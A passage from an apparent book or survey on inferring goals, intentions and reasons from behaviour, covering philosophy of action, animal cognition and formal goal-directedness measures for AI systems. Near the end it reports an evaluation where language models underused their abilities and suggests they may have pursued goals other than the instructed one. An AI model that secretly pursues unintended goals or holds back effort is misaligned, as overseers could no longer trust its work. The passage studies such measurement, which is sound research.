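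The last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and the term before it is how likely someone with that goal would be to take this path in this setting. In the model, people usually take efficient paths, but not always, so a detour makes a goal less likely without ruling it out.

Suppose a woman reaches a junction in an office corridor, and we think she is equally likely to want the kitchen or the exit. The kitchen is 6 steps away by the left turn and 8 by the right. The exit is 9 steps away by the left turn and 6 by the right. Suppose also each extra step makes a route half as likely. If she wants the kitchen, the right turn is a quarter as likely as the left, so she turns left with probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. If she wants the exit, the left turn is an eighth as likely as the right, so she turns left with probability (1/8)/(1 + 1/8), or about 0.11.

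After she turns left, the probability that she wants the kitchen is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.11), or about 88%. If the right-hand passage had been closed, she would have turned left in either case, and the probability would have stayed at 50%. The same movement can be good evidence of a goal in one setting and no evidence in another, much as the circle's jump meant different things to the two groups of infants. What we know beforehand also matters. If it is five o'clock and we already think the exit is nine times as likely as the kitchen, her left turn raises the probability of the kitchen to only 44%.

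Baker and colleagues showed people an animated figure moving around obstacles towards one of three marked places, and asked them at various points how likely each place was to be its goal. A version of their Bayesian model in which the figure could change its goal matched people's answers closely, with a correlation above 0.9. A simpler rule based only on the figure's latest move matched them less well. People therefore take earlier moves into account, but the match doesn't prove that they apply anything like Bayes' rule. Some formal measures of goal-directedness use similar reasoning.

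### When there is no goal

The office example left out the possibility that the thing at the junction has no goal. Suppose that it is a balloon drifting in the air, which is equally likely to go left or right. An observer who considers only the kitchen and the exit will still be 88% confident that it is heading for the kitchen. Now suppose she starts out 90% sure that it has no goal, and gives the kitchen and the exit 5% each. When the balloon goes left, the three possibilities get these scores:

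| Possibility | Probability beforehand | Chance of going left | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the kitchen | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 8% |
| Heading for the exit | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 1% |
| No goal | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 91% |

High confidence in one goal over another can therefore go with a very low probability that there is any goal at all.

People can get a strong impression of a goal from simple cues. Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman found that a single dot on a blank screen looks more alive when it changes speed and direction more sharply. Tao Gao and colleagues found that arrowheads that moved at random but always pointed at a particular disc seemed to be hunting it, but less so when they pointed at right angles to it. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon repeated Woodward's experiment with a box that moved by itself instead of a hand, and 5-month-olds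 responded as if the box's goal were one of the objects. Starting to move unaided, facing or approaching something, and going around obstacles can all give this impression, as can a chatbot's statement that it wants something.

An observer's confidence that something has a goal is good evidence only if people are confident much more often when there is a goal than when there isn't. In Heider and Simmel's experiment, 33 of 34 people described the shapes as living things, although the shapes had no goals. Even if everyone described real agents this way, the description would be only 1.03 times (34/33) as likely for a real agent as for the shapes. Someone who thought a goal was 50% likely should raise that to just under 51% after hearing such a description.

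That figure would be much too low for everyday life. Heider and Simmel designed their film to look like a story, and Brunswik insisted that researchers study people's judgements in the kinds of situations they normally face. Most things that chase other things in a field are animals, so someone who sees a fox chasing a rabbit is right to trust her impression. Such impressions are much less reliable when someone has designed a thing to produce the cues, or when the thing has learned to produce them for some other reason.

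Agreement between observers doesn't help much either. The students' descriptions of the film were similar because they had all seen the same movements and tended to interpret them in the same way. In the lens model, such agreement shows that people use the cues alike, not that the cues are valid. Changing the situation and seeing what happens is more useful. A fox whose path is blocked will find another way to the rabbit, but the large triangle will move exactly as before if someone holds a card against the screen in front of it.

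## Doing something for a reason

We may know what someone did, and that he did it on purpose, without knowing his reason. In 1785 the philosopher Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who treats every customer fairly, including children he could easily cheat. Suppose he gives a child the right change. He does so only because he would lose customers if he became known for cheating. A conscientious shopkeeper might give the same change because he thinks cheating is wrong.

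The selfish shopkeeper may also think that cheating is wrong. If so, he has that reason to give the right change, but it is not the reason he gives it. So a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

We could try to find out which reason moves a shopkeeper by changing the circumstances. If the child is a stranger who will leave town in an hour, the selfish shopkeeper can keep a coin without losing any customers, and he probably will. This is good evidence about his reason, but acting for a reason can't just be a matter of what someone would do without it. The conscientious shopkeeper might be a little vain about his reputation, so that he would still give the right change if he stopped caring about honesty, even though honesty could be what moves him today.

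### A belief and a desire that cause the action

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person acts for a reason when a belief and a desire cause her action and also show what appealed to her about it. He counted as a desire anything that can incline someone to act, from a sense of duty to a passing whim.

Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew. She wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do so, which gives her a reason to add it. But she might have this reason and add the sage only because someone jogged her hand, or because she mistook it for parsley. In those cases, her reason does not explain why the sage went into the stew.

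When Davidson wrote, many philosophers denied that reasons are causes. They thought we explain an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson replied that a driver could approach a turn, know that he ought to signal, and raise his arm for another reason, perhaps to wave to a friend. The pattern would be the same, so we can't tell from it that he raised his arm *because* he wanted to signal.

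Davidson also pointed out that a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. A man flips a switch to turn on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. He has done one thing, which we can describe in several ways. His wish for light explains why he turned on the light, but he had no reason to alert the prowler.

### The right cause in the wrong way

Davidson found the best-known counterexample to the simple version of his own account. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire caused him to let go, and they would have given him a reason to do so. The simple account therefore implies that he let go for a reason, even though he never chose to let go.

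Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. In another example, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman fired for a reason, and things went wrong only after the shot. The climber is a bigger problem for Davidson, because the climber didn't do anything for a reason.

Adding a desire to loosen his grip doesn't help, because that desire could unnerve him too. Davidson concluded that the belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way", and despaired of spelling out what that way is.

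In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil reviews attempts to solve this problem. Myles Brand proposed that nothing may come between the mental cause and the start of the bodily process. This excludes the climber's case, because nervousness came between the two. But Keil objects that it also excludes many clear cases of intentional action, since a gap between a thought and a movement doesn't normally stop an action from being intentional. If Brand allows only some intervening events, he still faces the original problem of saying which ones.

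Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop offer a more promising repair, which requires the movement to depend on the details of what the person intends. A climber who let go on purpose would have moved differently if he had intended to pay the rope out slowly or to use only his left hand, but this climber's trembling would have been much the same whatever he intended. The drawback, according to Keil, is that we can no longer explain the action just by citing the belief and desire that caused it, as Davidson hoped to, because we also need facts about what would have happened if the intention had been different.

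That drawback seems acceptable, but the requirement may still not be enough. A neurologist might read the climber's intentions from a scanner and use electrodes to move the climber's hands to match. The movements would depend on the climber's intentions in every detail, but the neurologist could decline to carry them out, so it is doubtful that the climber would be the one acting. To exclude this case, we would have to say what makes control of a movement a person's own.

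### Dretske on what a meaning can explain

Even when nothing goes wrong, the meaning of our beliefs might be irrelevant to what we do if beliefs are states of the brain. Nerve signals make muscles contract, and it seems they would do so whatever the signals meant. Similarly, in an example of Fred Dretske's, a soprano's high notes shatter a glass, but the meaning of her words has no effect on the glass.

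Dretske's answer, in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) illustrates it with a thermostat. When the house cools to 68 degrees, the fall in temperature is the *triggering cause* that makes the thermostat turn on the heater. The *structuring cause* is the work an electrician did years ago, which explains why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske gives a similar example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), where moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

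Dretske thought that what an internal state indicates can affect how learning connects it to behavior. Suppose a pigeon has one brain state, C, that occurs only when a lamp is green, and another, D, that occurs only when it is red. At first, each makes the pigeon peck at a key with probability 0.1. Pecking brings grain when the lamp is green and nothing when it is red, and each reward closes a fifth of the gap between the current probability and 1. After one rewarded peck, the probability that C produces a peck is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28. After two it is 0.42, and after ten it is about 0.90. The connection from D to pecking never gets stronger.

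C and D could be the same kind of cell, equally well placed to drive the muscles. C gained control of pecking because it indicated a green lamp, and D would have gained control if the experimenter had rewarded pecks at the red one. According to Dretske, C now has the function of indicating that the lamp is green, and so represents it as green. If a drug later sets off C in the dark, the pigeon will peck and C will wrongly represent the lamp as green. Dretske treats the pigeon's desire for grain as its tendency to form such connections when pecking brings grain.

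An obvious objection is that this explains how the wiring arose, not why the pigeon pecks now. Once the wiring is in place, the lamp triggers C and C triggers the peck, regardless of what C indicated in the past. Ludwig asks us to imagine a person who has existed for only five minutes. Like Davidson's Swampman, he has no learning history, but we would still say that he opened a window because he wanted fresh air. So when we ask people for their reasons, we don't seem to be asking how they learned to act as they do.

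Dretske can reply that the objection rests on a mistake about what needs explaining. For him, the pigeon's *behaviour* is the whole process of C producing the movement, just as my raising my arm is more than my arm's going up. A neuroscientist who traces the signals from eye to muscle explains why the pigeon's head moved forward. To explain the behaviour, we have to explain why C produces pecking rather than preening or nothing at all, and it does so because of what C indicated during training. In the same way, a program written years ago helps to explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor today.

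This reply works quite well for the pigeon, but Ludwig has two further objections. One is that C gets its function only by gaining control of pecking, so the function can't explain how it gained control. C gained control because it *indicated* a green lamp, which it did before it represented anything. Dretske could accept this and say that citing the function is a way of referring to that earlier fact, but then a state's meaning explains less than he claimed.

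Ludwig also objects that a belief is not linked to any single movement. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may insult you back, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. The same belief may later lead me to do something I have never done before, which no past training connected with that belief. A follower of Dretske would need to show how learning could give a state a role in combination with many other states, which is much harder than showing how learning could connect a state to a single movement such as a peck.

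### Can an animal have reasons of its own?

Davidson would deny that Dretske's pigeon acts intentionally, because he thought only creatures with language could. In his view, acting intentionally requires beliefs, and having beliefs requires being able to attribute them to others. In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2009) replies that we can understand what an agent is without appealing to beliefs this demanding.

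She cites an experiment by Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues in which seven-month-olds looked longer when one object seemed to set another moving without touching it, but not when people replaced the objects. Infants apparently expect people to move themselves well before they can attribute beliefs to anyone. The evidence concerns how infants think about agents, so it can't establish that any animal is one. It does suggest that someone could sensibly call a squirrel an agent while doubting that it has beliefs.

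An agent might still not act for reasons. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes a demanding view, taken partly from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, on which acting for a reason may require representing the reason *as* a reason, thinking about it, and accepting or rejecting it. One motive for this requirement is that the brain makes many calculations about how to move a limb that we can't reflect on and that don't seem to be our reasons for anything. Dung holds that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons is enough for acting for reasons, but leaves open whether it is necessary. He also reports Patrick Butlin's more permissive view that a learner acts for reasons if it works out what its actions will lead to and how valuable the results will be.

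The demanding view begins with human adults, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that this starting point makes simpler kinds of agency hard to explain. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, begins with animals and sets two conditions for acting for a reason. First, the animal must be able to combine ends and means flexibly, trying different means to one end and using one means for different ends. Second, it must be able to make mistakes. For example, a chimpanzee that pokes too thick a stick into a termite mound has chosen the wrong means of getting termites, rather than the right means of breaking a stick.

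A thermostat has a little flexibility. But when a hot lamp beside it keeps the heating off in a cold room, its own tendencies don't determine whether it has failed to heat the room or succeeded in responding to the temperature beside it. Hurley thinks an animal's evolutionary history can supply a standard for what counts as a mistake, because it gives the animal's behaviour functions. A designer's purpose might do the same for the thermostat, but Hurley also requires much more complex and flexible control.

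Neither of Hurley's conditions requires full concepts, meaning concepts that an animal could take apart, recombine and apply to any subject. An animal's reasons may instead be *context-bound*. Suppose a monkey has seen that A outranks B and that B outranks C. It may work out that A outranks C and choose its allies accordingly, yet be unable to make the same inference about which tree has the most fruit. Hurley says such an animal has "islands of practical rationality", though she offers this as a possibility, not a finding.

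The chimpanzees that could choose the smaller quantity when it was a numeral, but not when it was sweets, may be a real example. Sarah Boysen and colleagues later offered five chimpanzees a numeral on one side and sweets on the other. If the chimpanzees' only difficulty had been the pull of the sweets, this should have been especially hard, because only one side had sweets. Three did as well as they did with two numerals, and the other two did no better than chance. Hurley suggests that the symbols made a reason available to the chimpanzees instead of merely helping them to resist temptation, but mixed results from five animals are weak evidence.

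People's reasoning can also depend on context. In Peter Wason's task, people see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and have to choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is the D and the 7, but 90 to 95% choose something else. They do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and they have to look for cheats. We don't conclude that people lack the concept of "if", because their speech provides other evidence that they have it, but we seldom have such evidence for animals.

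Experimenters can test whether an animal's reasons are context-bound by checking whether an inference transfers from one context to another. They could teach a monkey, one pair at a time, that tree A has more fruit than B, B more than C, C more than D, and D more than E, and then let it choose between B and D. B and D were each the better tree in one pair and the worse in another, so the monkey can't succeed by picking the tree that has usually been better. If monkeys that reason this way about rank fail with fruit, their reasons are probably context-bound. If they succeed, they might still have two separate abilities, so it would be better evidence of a general ability if practice with one kind of inference helped with the other.

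An animal grasps a reason *as* a reason only if it responds to whether its evidence is any good, and transfer doesn't show that it does. Suppose an ape sees a few crumbs beside one box, hears what sounds like food rattling in another, and chooses the second box. It then discovers that the rattle came from a loudspeaker. If it switches to the box with the crumbs, without any training on loudspeakers, it has treated the rattle as evidence that could turn out to be worthless.

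An ape that did this would come much closer to meeting the demanding standard. The two views disagree most clearly about an animal that is flexible and correctable among its own kind but fails both tests. Hurley would say that it acts for reasons within that context, while a defender of the demanding view would say that it doesn't act for reasons at all. More observations of the animal would not settle which standard is better. But the card task counts against requiring each act to use a general ability to reason, since people who fail to use that ability still seem to act for reasons.

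### Intention as a difference to what is worth doing

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) mathematically defines the intention behind an action, in a way meant to apply to both people and machines. Under this definition, an outcome was part of your reason for acting if you would have had no need to act had the outcome been certain anyway. For example, someone who waters her plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were going to grow just as well without her.

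The definition concerns an agent that follows a *policy*, which is a rule for what to do given what it observes. The agent has a model of the world, made up of variables such as "does the insurer pay?". A *setting* is one way for all the chance factors in this model to turn out. *Expected utility* is how good the agent expects the results of a policy to be, by its own lights. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a group of variables O in setting e if it meets three conditions:

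1. There is a group of variables Y that includes all of O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y. The set for every variable in O includes e.
2. The agent could have followed some other policy, π′, such that

   expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed

   where "with Y fixed" means that each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π, in each of the settings in its set.
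3. The inequality no longer holds if we remove any variables from Y or any settings from their sets.

In an example from the paper, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 30, and his regret about the car costs him 5. Starting the fire is then worth 100 − 30 − 5 = 65, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. There are no chance factors here, so we can ignore the settings and ask what happens if we fix various outcomes while Bob leaves the garage alone:

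| Outcomes fixed | Worth to Bob of leaving the garage alone | At least 65? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| The insurer pays | 100 | Yes |
| Alice's car burns | −5 | No |
| The insurer pays and Alice's car burns | 95 | Yes |

Fixing the payment is enough to make the fire pointless, so Bob intended to get the payment. Fixing only the loss of the car does not make the fire pointless. Fixing both satisfies the inequality, but so does fixing the payment alone, so condition 3 excludes the car. Its destruction was a side effect, even though Bob knew it would happen.

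The definition allows for groups of variables because people often have several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity at a cost of 5. She helps people, impresses her friends and pays less tax, and each benefit is worth 4 to her, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If we fix one benefit, so that she gets it whether or not she gives, keeping the money is worth only 4. If we fix any two, keeping the money is worth 8, which is more than giving. Each benefit belongs to a pair that satisfies all the conditions, so she intended all three. Condition 3 excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also gets but doesn't care about.

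The settings exclude lucky results. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever he did.

The definition also distinguishes the selfish shopkeeper from a kind one who wants the child to have her money. Suppose his customers' trust is worth 10 to the selfish shopkeeper, and a coin he could keep is worth 1. If he were certain to keep their trust, he would cheat, because cheating would be worth 11 and honesty only 10. He therefore gives the right change with the intention of keeping their trust. The kind shopkeeper would still prefer honesty, so he has no such intention. The definition is harder to apply to a conscientious shopkeeper. He refuses to cheat because cheating is wrong, not because of what honesty brings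 about, so there may be no outcome we could guarantee that would remove his reason.

Deviant causal chains are a problem here too. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Their definition correctly implies that he did not intend this death, because in his model of the world the pedestrian and his uncle are different people. But suppose that Louis recognizes his uncle and loses control because the sight unnerves him. If we count the swerve as his policy, the definition implies that he intentionally killed his uncle, and it gives the same wrong answer about the climber. To avoid this, we have to decide beforehand that Louis didn't choose to swerve, because the definition identifies which outcomes an agent chose its policy for but assumes that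 the agent chose it.

An observer usually can't look up an agent's utilities or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version, which replaces condition 2 with a test of whether the agent changes its policy when we fix the outcomes in Y. They offer a proof that the two versions agree if the agent always follows the best policy, however we change its environment, and switches only when another policy is strictly better. Exact ties look like an exception. If watering the plants has no downside for the agent, then fixing their growth makes staying indoors exactly as good as watering, and the agent may go on watering. By the original definition it intended the plants to grow, but an observer would see no change. The paper also tries the behavioural version on a language model, where it is much less clear that the proof's assumptions hold.

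## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Ward and colleagues' behavioural test is meant to identify which outcomes an agent acts for. Dennett's intentional stance suggests a way to measure the extent to which a system acts for any outcome. If a goal is worth attributing to a system when doing so helps us predict what the system does, the accuracy of those predictions can serve as a score. AI researchers have developed several formal measures from this idea, partly to find out whether a trained system is pursuing something its designers did not intend.

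### How much a goal helps to predict a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, imagine a mouse that can tell whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right. Each side is equally likely, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. They ask how much better we can predict the mouse's behaviour if we assume that it wants the cheese.

"It wants the cheese" can't mean that it always gets the cheese, or one wrong turn would refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a cheese-seeker could have. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still succeeding that often, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness, and they call their score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. In simple cases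 like this one, the policies have the form

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β measures how reliably the system picks the better option. If β is 0, it chooses at random. If cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and no cheese is worth −1, a β of about 1.1 makes it choose correctly 90% of the time.

The score is the average advantage of the best-fitting policy over a uniform guess:

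score = maximum over these policies of the average of [ln(probability the policy gives to the action taken) − ln(1 / number of options)]

If the system makes several decisions, we add up the advantages. For the mouse, the best-fitting policy gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9, so the first logarithm averages 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. A uniform guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. If the mouse chooses the cheese side nine times out of ten, its behaviour is about 40 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under random choice.

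A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that always turned left would score 0, because it would find the cheese only half the time. A mouse that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The score provably has three properties we would want. It stays the same if we rescale the utilities, for example by making cheese worth 100 instead of 1. It ranges from zero to the sum of ln(number of options) over all the decisions, and reaches that maximum if each decision has a single best action and the system always takes it. And it is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. Because the maximum grows with the number of decisions, the score measures how much evidence we have of a goal, not how badly the system wants it. A mouse that makes ten correct turns in a maze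 can score ten times as high as an equally hungry mouse that makes only one.

If we don't know what the goal might be, we can calculate the score for many possible goals and take the highest. This is related to inverse planning, which infers which goal someone has, but the score measures how much any goal helps predict behaviour. However, the score doesn't separate ends from means well. If a system's choices can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system will score at least as high for some goal concerning the earlier outcome as for any goal concerning the later one. For example, a mouse that can reach the cheese only through a certain door will score at least as high for some goal concerning the door as for reaching the cheese.

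### Why a high score is not enough

The score compares the goal only with a uniform guess, so it ignores the fact that the rule "move towards the smell of cheese" predicts the mouse's behaviour exactly as well as the goal does. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off gets the highest possible score for a device with two options. Bennett's unity condition would exclude the thermostat because one mechanical rule accounts for its behaviour equally well, but the score includes no penalty for such simplicity. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and others does compare goal-based and mechanical explanations, by estimating the probability that a system is an agent with a goal and not "just a device".

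The result also depends on which outcomes we consider. If we count a system's own actions as outcomes, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, since we can say that its goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They avoid the problem by choosing outcomes that exclude the actions, and mention that we could penalize complicated goals instead.

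McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how general this problem is. They describe a system by its policy, the probability of each action given all its past sensor inputs and actions. An observer then makes up an environment, which need not resemble the real one, and specifies what counts as success in it. The system's inputs may never reveal whether it has succeeded. The observer may attribute to the system the beliefs and goal that this environment represents if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once.

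By this standard, every system has beliefs and a goal, because we can always imagine an environment in which success is certain whatever the system does, and there its policy is as good as any other. A stricter standard requires the policy to be the only best one. McGregor and colleagues prove that the policies that meet it are exactly the deterministic ones, which involve no chance. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic ones, at least one of which must do as well as the mixture, so it can't be the only best policy.

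They also work out how the attributed beliefs should change over time. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters place X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters place Y, where only action B would bring success. It can't tell the two places apart. The system should choose B even though it is probably in X, because its choice matters only if it has not yet succeeded. We can make sense of its behaviour by saying that it always believes it has failed so far. This belief will usually be false, even though the system is doing as well as it can.

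McGregor and colleagues accept that Dennett's idea requires a way to tell which attributions are better than others, and that their framework doesn't offer one. Their theorem therefore doesn't refute interpretationism, but it shows that an interpretationist needs more than a goal that fits what a system does. The goal also has to simplify the description or predict something new.

### Changing what actions do

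In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The definition adds a new prediction, about what the system would do in that case. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If we treat its size as a choice among ten possible sizes, the rock gets the maximum goal-directedness score of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. But it would not change its size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

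They also use a mouse as an example, this time on ice. It chooses left or right, but slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese and has got used to the new ice should choose left.

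The words "has got used to" are essential because if we changed the ice for a single trial without warning, the mouse would still go right, however goal-directed it was. The experimenter has to change the ice for a long series of trials, wait until the mouse's behaviour settles, and then compare its new policy with the old one.

To separate ends from means, the experimenter can also give the mouse cheese with a fixed probability wherever it ends up. If the mouse no longer adapts to the state of the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. A full test therefore needs at least four series of trials, with each kind of ice tested both when the chance of cheese depends on the mouse's position and when it doesn't.

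A thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent by this criterion. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it qualify together. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reward. The policy is fixed once training ends, and it usually won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. To apply the test, researchers have to retrain the system in each altered environment. The training process then passes, but the finished policy is generally not an agent. With a person, we may be able to explain the change in a sentence instead of running a series of trials. Similarly, a language model that changes its plan when a user describes the new situation could pass without retraining.

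This test resembles contingency degradation, and Hershberger's chicks mostly failed a very similar one. Their failure is not good evidence that they didn't want the food. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly if every agent responds optimally to every change. A slow or inflexible learner violates this assumption, so adapting is much better evidence that a system has a goal than failing to adapt is that it lacks one.

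Another objection, from MacDermott and colleagues, is that the procedure requires a researcher to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and others as ordinary events. The same mouse in their own example counts as an agent if the model includes labelled mechanisms but not if it leaves them out. They prefer a score that doesn't depend on such labels and that allows for degrees of goal-directedness. They concede that their score describes behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets, and that Kenton and colleagues' interventions might help to distinguish a true goal from one that merely correlates with it.

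### Willingness and ability

A poor chess player may be trying as hard as a champion. If we measure goal-directedness by success, we will underrate systems that are trying hard but have little ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

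goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of abilities − result of random choices)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

They tested this with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To find out how well the model could measure, they separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors as large as the model's and always chose the two blocks with the highest estimates. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm. The model's score is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

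In another task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one was as tall as possible. In a third task, it also had to build these towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. They ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that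 it should probably take more measurements. It took no more, and the towers it built were not the best possible.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking was also similar when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score reflects a fairly general tendency. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

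It is unclear whether this shows a lack of willingness. Long conversations can make language models less accurate, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the separate steps within one long conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so length was not the main problem. The models' written reasoning also showed that they nearly always knew they should measure first and then build. But deciding how many measurements a larger task requires may itself be an ability, and the separate tasks didn't test it. The models may also have been pursuing another goal, while the score covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may train models to keep their answers short, and a model that had learned to do so would have a motive to stop measuring early. All eight models are now well out of date, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

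### Missing cheese, mozzarella and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse looking for cheese where there is none. Every route is equally good, so a random walk looks like the best possible search. They make a similar point with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

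MacDermott and colleagues' definition already covers the case where every policy has the same result. The most random policy with that result is a uniform guess, so every mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may cover some of their cases, but object that all behaviour then counts as equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is harmless if zero means "no evidence", as MacDermott and colleagues intend. The case still exposes a limit, because a mouse searching an empty maze may well want cheese, just as the cat at the empty mouse hole wants a mouse. To find out whether it does, we have to watch it in mazes that contain cheese, which Bennett's comparison set allows for.

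The definitions are less helpful for deciding how finely to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, mozzarella, or an end to its hunger? We can answer some of these questions by experiment. If we put cheddar on one side and mozzarella on the other, and the mouse chooses the cheddar 90% of the time, the hypothesis that it wants cheddar scores 0.37 nats and the hypothesis that it wants any cheese scores zero. But we can always think of a finer distinction that we haven't tested.

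In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff and reach any of four goal squares. The policy scored 18.9 for the goal of reaching any of the four, but 35.4 for a goal that their search procedure found. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal limited to those squares predicted its route better. The score therefore favoured a narrower goal than the one the policy served. Following Kenton and colleagues' criterion, one could reveal the broader goal by blocking the nearest squares and recalculating the best policy.

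In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice can each smell the cheese and see what the other decides. What each mouse should do depends on what the other will do. MacDermott and colleagues' models don't allow such circles of influence. Part of the problem comes from the setup, because two mice that move at the same moment can't both react to each other's move. If each sees only the other's previous move, the circle disappears from the sequence of events. It remains in their strategies, since a mouse may bluff by walking away from the cheese. Kenton and colleagues do allow circles between strategies, and their procedure can identify several agents with different goals, but it can't separate agents that share a goal. In a model of a robot helping a person get what the person wants, it treats the two as a single agent. Methods from game theory can handle bluffing mice in principle, but the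 amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

These objections show that a score depends on how we describe the system, its options and its possible goals. But once we have chosen a description, whether the goal scores 0.37 nats or zero is a fact about the mouse, so the score is not merely subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger case when they warn researchers not to treat a score as a measurement of a hidden property, because nothing in these definitions requires the system to contain a representation of its goal.

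### What past choices leave open

Even if we know a system's goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for a system that has a model of the world and always chooses what it expects to be best. The proof assumes that an observer can see how well each choice turns out by the system's own standard, and that the system is *grounded*, meaning that it has correct beliefs about what each choice would lead to in the environment where it learned.

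In their example, a system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Good blood pressure affects whether patients recover, and 40% of patients have it. Doctors then start giving everyone a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the disease that fit all the earlier data equally well:

| Situation | Recover with A | Recover with B | Better treatment |
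|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| After the second drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| After the second drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

The models differ because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond when their blood pressure is good. The system may have learned either model, and we can't tell which from its past choices.

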